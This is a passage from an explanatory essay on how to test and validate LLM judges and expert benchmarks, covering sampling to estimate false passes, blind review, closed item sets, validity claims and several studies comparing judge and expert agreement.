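The owner has to scale up the error count from the sample, because correcting only the four false passes that the experts found would give a score of 64%, still too high. The sample also has to be random. Experts would find more errors by checking suspicious passes, but the owner couldn't scale up that count to estimate the total.

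This takes 36 extra readings and leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around the 60% would extend about 4.5 points in each direction. Finding no errors in the sample would not prove there were none among the 108. If seven of the 108 were false passes, a sample of 36 would miss all seven about 5% of the time.

Experts don't need to check every failure either. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 3,000 specimens are grouped by the four combinations of earlier results, and 200 from each group are checked with a perfect but expensive test. Those 800 checks estimate sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 checks on specimens chosen without regard to the earlier results. Benchmark designers can likewise group answers by the judge's marks, so that experts spend more of their time where errors are likely.

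Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method needs a new expert-marked sample for each model, which is a lot of expert work on a leaderboard with dozens of models. Sampling passes only from the models whose failures experts have already reviewed would take less work.

### Opening objections to everyone

A developer has no reason to report its own model's false passes, but its rivals do. If A's and B's developers could see and challenge each other's marks, together they might find most of the errors in the last table.

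This requires the owner to publish the models' answers along with the questions and keys, which developers can then train on. It also favors developers with enough staff to search their rivals' answers, and can produce many weak objections that experts have to read. Independent researchers may be better placed to object, since they don't gain from a particular ranking, but someone usually has to pay them.

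### Keeping reviewers blind to the marks

The blind files from the previous section hide the marks and mix failures with passes, so reviewers do not expect a fault. They also show how often reviewers object to items that gave no sign of trouble, as in BioEVAL.

Hiding the marks doesn't help if the file contains only failures, because reviewers will soon guess what they are reading and the false passes are still missing. A mixed file takes more of the experts' time because it includes items that are mostly fine. In BioEVAL's audit, 122 of the 231 votes went to the easy questions.

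Benchmark owners can also keep the model's results out of the decision to delete an item. The experts then judge only whether the question is clear and the answer key is right, so their decision doesn't depend on whether a model passed or failed.

### Closing some items to feedback

A benchmark's owner can set aside some items whose marks developers never see and can't dispute. If these items are otherwise similar to the rest, the gap between a model's scores on the two sets shows how much the feedback has changed its score.

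The score on closed items can also be wrong. In the first example, a model would score 66% on items where experts had reviewed the failures and 54% on items that nobody had corrected, and neither score is accurate. The closed items therefore need occasional audits that are scheduled independently of complaints and sample both passes and failures.

Closed items are also expensive, since experts have to write enough of them to give a precise score. With 200 items in each set, the 12-point gap in this example would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so a much smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Wrong answer keys can also go uncorrected longer in the closed set, because the developers who read failed answers most closely never see that set.

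## When agreement validates a benchmark and when it does not

The tests and corrections described so far make a benchmark's marks more accurate, but people use scores for decisions that depend on much more than accurate marking. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and picks the one with the highest score on a medical benchmark. The hospital is relying on four claims:

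- **The marks follow the rubric.** The judge awards the points that a careful expert would award with the same rubric.
- **The rubric rewards good work.** An answer with more points is better advice.
- **The items represent the field.** The questions resemble those that the hospital's patients ask.
- **The score supports the decision.** The gap between the models is real, and large enough to matter in use.

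The hospital's conclusion holds only if all of the claims are true. For example, the second claim is false if the warfarin rubric lacks its ibuprofen line, however well the judge grades.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this way of thinking from psychological testing. It treats validity as a property of a conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can support a valid conclusion for one purpose and an invalid one for another. The procedure is to state the conclusion precisely, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. The hospital might start with "this model gives the safest advice" and narrow that to "this model meets more of the physicians' criteria on written questions".

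Agreement between an LLM judge and experts is mainly evidence that the judge's marks follow the rubric. In the usual test, both mark the same answers with the same rubric, so the experts have no chance to object to its criteria. If the experts instead rate each answer as a whole, without seeing the rubric, agreement is also some evidence that better answers get higher marks under the rubric. Neither version tests whether the benchmark's items represent the field, because all the answers are responses to those items.

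### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Even the claim about marking needs more than one kind of test. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, which chose the better of two answers on three general benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

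The study used three protocols:

- **Agreement:** the judge gives one verdict per pair, and the researchers compare it with the label.
- **Consistency:** the judge marks each pair three to five times, with the answers in both orders.
- **Bias audit:** the researchers check whether the judge favours the first or second position, or the longer answer.

The 34 to 41 point gap between percent agreement and kappa mentioned earlier comes from MT-Bench, where the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of .51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. If "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, markers would agree a third of the time by luck, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about .77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out. On RewardBench, where the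 labels have no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

Two judges were biased but so consistent that a test that only repeated the same prompt would have ranked them among the best. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts on MT-Bench, with an alpha of .99 between runs, yet it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time instead of half. On JudgeBench, its alpha between runs was .98, but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs, and its kappa with the correct labels was only .29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem.

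A judge's results on one benchmark were also a poor guide to its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar kappas on MT-Bench (.47 and .49), where the labels record what people preferred. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, the kappas were .28 and .88. An expert benchmark needs a judge that can recognise correct answers, so agreement with people's general preferences is weak evidence that a judge is suitable. These results come from a single prompt with the models' extended reasoning switched off or limited, and other settings could produce different rankings.

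### Lawyers' rubric scores and lawyers' choices

*JudgmentBench* tests whether rubrics give better work higher scores, using answers whose order of quality the researchers set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each answer set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to that answer's level.

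The 51 lawyers alternated between tasks where they scored the three answers with a rubric written by experts and tasks where they compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one. GPT-5.4 then judged the answers both ways. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
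| Lawyers' pooled order against the intended order (rank correlation) | .908 | .150 |
| Single judgments by lawyers that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Lawyers' median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| GPT-5.4's order against the lawyers' order (rank correlation) | .375 | .200 |
| GPT-5.4's order against the intended order (rank correlation) | .421 | −.250 |

The lawyers' .908 overstates how accurate comparison was for any one lawyer. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores helps much less when the rubric barely separates the levels. Two answers from different levels earned the same points on a single criterion about three quarters of the time.

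Agreement would not have established validity here. A judge that exactly reproduced every lawyer's rubric score would have agreed perfectly with the experts, but its ranking, like theirs, would have correlated with the intended ranking at only .15.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores ranked the answers even less accurately, because of deductions. From the lowest level to the highest, the answers earned an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points but lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The excellent answers therefore scored lowest. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 would have scored excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores made little difference to how those scores ranked the answers.

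Nagl replies that the three levels were produced by prompting and that nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers. Both objections are fair. Asking a model for an "intermediate" answer doesn't guarantee a worse one, and when GPT-5.4 compared the two pairs of adjacent levels, it preferred the higher level only 69 and 67 times out of 100. But errors in the intended order would lower the results of both methods, so they can't easily explain why the rubrics did so much worse. The lack of validation could explain it, since other rubrics might have done better.

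Length is a bigger problem for the comparison method. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent answers and generated new lower-level answers that were longer. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and the share of choices favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for excellent answers was associated with length. They would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long, which is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although length may have affected the rubric scores too. The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer answers, since longer legal memos often contain more analysis.

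*JudgmentBench* therefore gives good reason to doubt that these rubrics measured overall quality, but weaker reason to believe that the lawyers' choices measured it. As Nagl's objection implies, a benchmark owner can check a rubric by applying it to answers that experts have already graded and seeing whether the points rise with the grades. Comparisons could provide those grades if the answers are similar in length. They are less useful as the benchmark's only marking method, because a preference alone doesn't show a developer which requirement its model missed.

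### When the judge and the experts share a wrong key

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the ideal judge as one that follows the reference answer it receives. If that answer is wrong, experts who mark with the same key may repeat the judge's error, and that shared error will produce high agreement. An agreement test that used the faulty keys in the physics audit could have missed them all.

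*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) measured this problem on open-ended factual questions. It found 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators judged factually correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Judges that received relevant facts from a search gave them average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

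The references were much more often incomplete than wrong. Across 624 answers, marking against them produced 5 false passes and 66 false fails. It therefore makes sense for experts in an agreement test to mark at least some answers before they see the references, and to look up the facts themselves.

### Agreement with which experts?

Training experts on a rubric, as in the practice rounds in *PatientAgentBench*, can raise their agreement by teaching them the benchmark owner's interpretation of a criterion that other experts would interpret differently. If the owner also writes that interpretation into the judge's prompt, high agreement between the judge and the trained experts shows only that both follow it.

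*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) shows how one person's judgments can dominate the reference labels. The study's author and two clinicians judged whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. The author and one clinician agreed on 47, with a kappa of .88, but the kappa between the two clinicians was .47. A majority vote of the three would mostly have repeated the author's labels, so the study uses the two clinicians' labels as its main reference.

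A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on who is on the panel. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at .43 to .61 with those of three experts, but at only .03 to .07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did, so the two groups were probably applying different standards.

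The owner of a medical benchmark has good reason to prefer experts to crowdworkers, but experts from different specialties or countries could also grade differently. Before claiming that a judge agrees with "physicians", the owner could test it against a second panel of physicians from another institution who know the rubric only from its text.

### Judges that agree mainly with one another

Agreement among LLM judges is easy to measure, but it is not a substitute for expert marks. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression and explain its reasoning. Three senior law students and three LLM judges rated the answers on 22 cases. They assessed whether each of four legal steps was present, how comprehensive it was compared with the court's own assessment,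 and how concise the whole answer was.

Krippendorff's alpha was .41 among the judges and .09 among the students. Alpha between the judges and the students' consensus ranged from .16 to .33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The figures show only that the judges shared a standard to some extent. The students' ratings are too inconsistent to show whether that standard was a good one. An alpha of .41 indicates limited reliability, and the students agreed so little with one another that even an excellent judge could not have matched them closely. Their alpha is also lower because most of their ratings were high.

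LLM judges can also share a bias. In the medical study with two clinicians, judges from four companies were all more lenient than the stricter clinician. Where GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human marks, it was too lenient 16 times and too strict once.

The problem is worse for some criteria than for others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on the same set of cultural questions. For quality of task performance, the average correlation between a judge and a person was .418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. For two criteria that are more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% of the correlation between two people.

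### Same ranking, different pass marks

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, reports several agreement statistics because each can reveal a failure that the others miss. One of these failures is constant strictness, which correlation can't detect. German law exams have a scale from 0 to 18, with 4 points needed to pass. Suppose a judge is always two points stricter than the examiners:

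| Answer | Examiners | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (fail) | 1 (fail) |
| B | 5 (pass) | 3 (fail) |
| C | 7 (pass) | 5 (pass) |
| D | 9 (pass) | 7 (pass) |
| E | 12 (pass) | 10 (pass) |

The ranking is identical, but the judge fails B. The average error of two points and the pass/fail kappa of only .55 both reveal the problem. The Polish exam study is a more extreme case, because its judge gave high marks to three judgments that the examiners had failed.

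The human rights study showed the same pattern. Students and judges ranked its three prompts in the same order for how comprehensive the reasoning was, but the judges scored each one lower. The students' averages were 3.95, 4.22 and 4.45 out of 5, and the judges' were 3.61, 4.00 and 4.13. If the required average were 4.1, two prompts would pass on the students' scores but only one on the judges'.

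*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares alpha with rank correlation to tell differences in strictness from real disagreement. If judges differ in strictness but rank answers alike, alpha will be low and rank correlation high. When three judges marked 200 answers on each of the benchmark's measures, the two statistics were nearly equal (.55 and .57 for one measure), so adjusting for strictness would have removed little of the disagreement.

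### What agreement is enough for

A good agreement test, with held-out marks and a fair comparison, shows that an LLM judge can replace one expert marker. This holds only for the tested rubric, for answers similar to those tested, and by the standards of the experts who took part.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses agreement in this limited way. It compared its judges with the combined labels of five experts on three measures and got kappas of .77, .82 and .84. The kappas between pairs of experts ranged from .62 to .88, .82 to .91 and .74 to .90, respectively. The study concludes that the judges are suitable for scoring the benchmark at scale, which concerns only the marking. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because, as in the majority comparisons discussed earlier, combined labels are easier to match than one expert's labels.

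Whether agreement is enough depends on the use:

| Use of the judge or score | Is agreement with experts enough? |
|---|---|
| Marking more answers with the same rubric | Yes, if the new answers resemble those in the test |
| Checking whether a new version of a model meets more of the criteria | Usually, if the judge and items stay the same |
| Choosing which answers an expert should read | Yes, if the test shows that the judge rarely passes serious errors |
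| Claiming that one model is better at medicine or law | No, this also needs evidence about the rubric and the items |
| Approving a model for use with patients or clients | No, this also needs a justified pass mark and evidence from real use |

Nagl makes a similar distinction for law exams. Current evidence supports using rubric judges for benchmarks, to give students feedback and to assist examiners, but not to replace examiners when a grade counts.

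Even for uses where agreement is enough to validate a benchmark, a single agreement figure can hide failures. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring false passes and false fails for each checklist item against trusted labels, instead of relying on one reliability coefficient for the whole rubric.

It also helps to separate items by how much the experts agreed, because a judge's disagreement with a unanimous panel is much clearer evidence of a mistake than its disagreement with a divided one. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found only partial consensus among human raters on 29% to 60% of items, depending on the benchmark and criterion, and low consensus on 3% to 50%.

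### Evidence about the rubric

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that many studies of LLM judges test mainly *face validity*, meaning whether the judge's output looks reasonable. A reasonable-looking output is weak evidence because a language model can write a coherent explanation for a wrong mark. Having the judge mark answers of known quality is a harder test. For example, Farrow and colleagues planted medical errors in answers and found that some rubrics had no criterion for a dangerous mistake. Comparing explanations would not have revealed this gap.

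The answers must be as good or as flawed as the test assumes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) planted faults in answers about which rules apply to a case, and had human readers check the material. The readers' settled verdicts differed from the AI-built key on 18 of 60 cases, and they accepted only 23 of the 40 answers that were supposed to be correct. The key often applied one rule and missed a second clause that also affected the result. The test would have counted a judge's correct objection to such an answer as a false alarm.

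The researchers had planned to go ahead only if 95% of the supposedly correct answers passed this check. Fewer did, but instead of applying the rule, they reported the shortfall and added an analysis that excluded the affected cases. This is more informative than hiding the problem, but a minimum standard protects readers only if the researchers keep to it.

Having experts review the rubric's content takes less work than building such a test. Specialists who did not write the rubric can list the main points before reading it, then check it for missing criteria, as suggested earlier for model-written drafts.

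### Evidence about the items and the decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow a score to predict performance on new questions. The test questions must be independent of the models, so the models must not have been trained on them. The questions must also be drawn independently and at random from the population of interest, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions can sometimes suffice.

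Expert benchmarks rarely meet the condition that their questions be drawn at random from the work they are meant to represent. Experts often write questions they find interesting, and Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Scores on such a set can show progress on hard questions, but they don't predict how often a model will be right in ordinary work.

The tasks in *JudgmentBench* have a better basis because their mix follows how lawyers spend their billable time. This supports conclusions about transactional work and litigation at large US firms. The tasks leave out criminal, family and immigration law, as well as live work such as negotiating a deal, so a high score would be weak evidence of a model's value to a legal aid office.

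A trial in real work can test the whole chain at once. Suppose a law firm randomly assigns one of two models to each new task for a month, without telling its lawyers which model they are using or how it scored. The lawyers record how long they spend correcting each draft and which errors they find. If the higher-scoring model saves more time and makes fewer serious errors, the firm has direct evidence that the score is useful for its decision. If it doesn't, the firm still has to find out which of the four claims failed. The lawyers may miss some errors, so independent experts should check a sample of the finished work.

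Outcomes, such as court rulings, depend less on experts' opinions, but they can measure something other than the quality of an answer. Raina and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's predictions with the court's rulings. The prompt that produced the lowest-rated reasoning also produced the most accurate predictions, at 82%. The other two prompts reached 77%, the same accuracy as predicting a violation every time.

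With only 22 cases, the difference between 82% and 77% is a single ruling, which doesn't show that better reasoning leads to worse predictions. Outcomes are also partly outside a model's control. A sound legal argument can lose, and a patient can get worse after good advice. A useful outcome study therefore needs many cases and an outcome that the answers can affect, such as whether patients take the right dose.

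### How often benchmark papers provide such evidence

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well benchmark papers support their claims about what the benchmarks measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model and then by people left 445. A team of 29 experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

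| What the review checked | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% (47.8% of these definitions are contested) |
| Uses only questions that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Uses such questions for part of the benchmark | another 27.0% |
| Samples at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

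Designers can't show that a rubric rewards good work without defining good work. Experts may disagree about what counts as good legal reasoning, so a contested definition is not always a fault. But a paper then needs to state which definition it uses, so that readers don't interpret the score using a different one.

Almost two fifths of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain, which may not represent the field. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. A medical licensing exam could mislead similarly if it always supplies the facts that a real patient forgets to mention.

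Statistical testing is uncommon, and without an estimate of uncertainty, a hospital choosing between models can't tell whether a 2-point lead reflects a better model or a lucky sample of questions. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with experts would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the limited number of questions.

The review's coding was only moderately reliable, with an average kappa of .52 on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, so small differences between its percentages mean little. The review also covers an earlier and broader set of benchmarks than those discussed here. Only 17.1% of them used a language model as a judge, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences.
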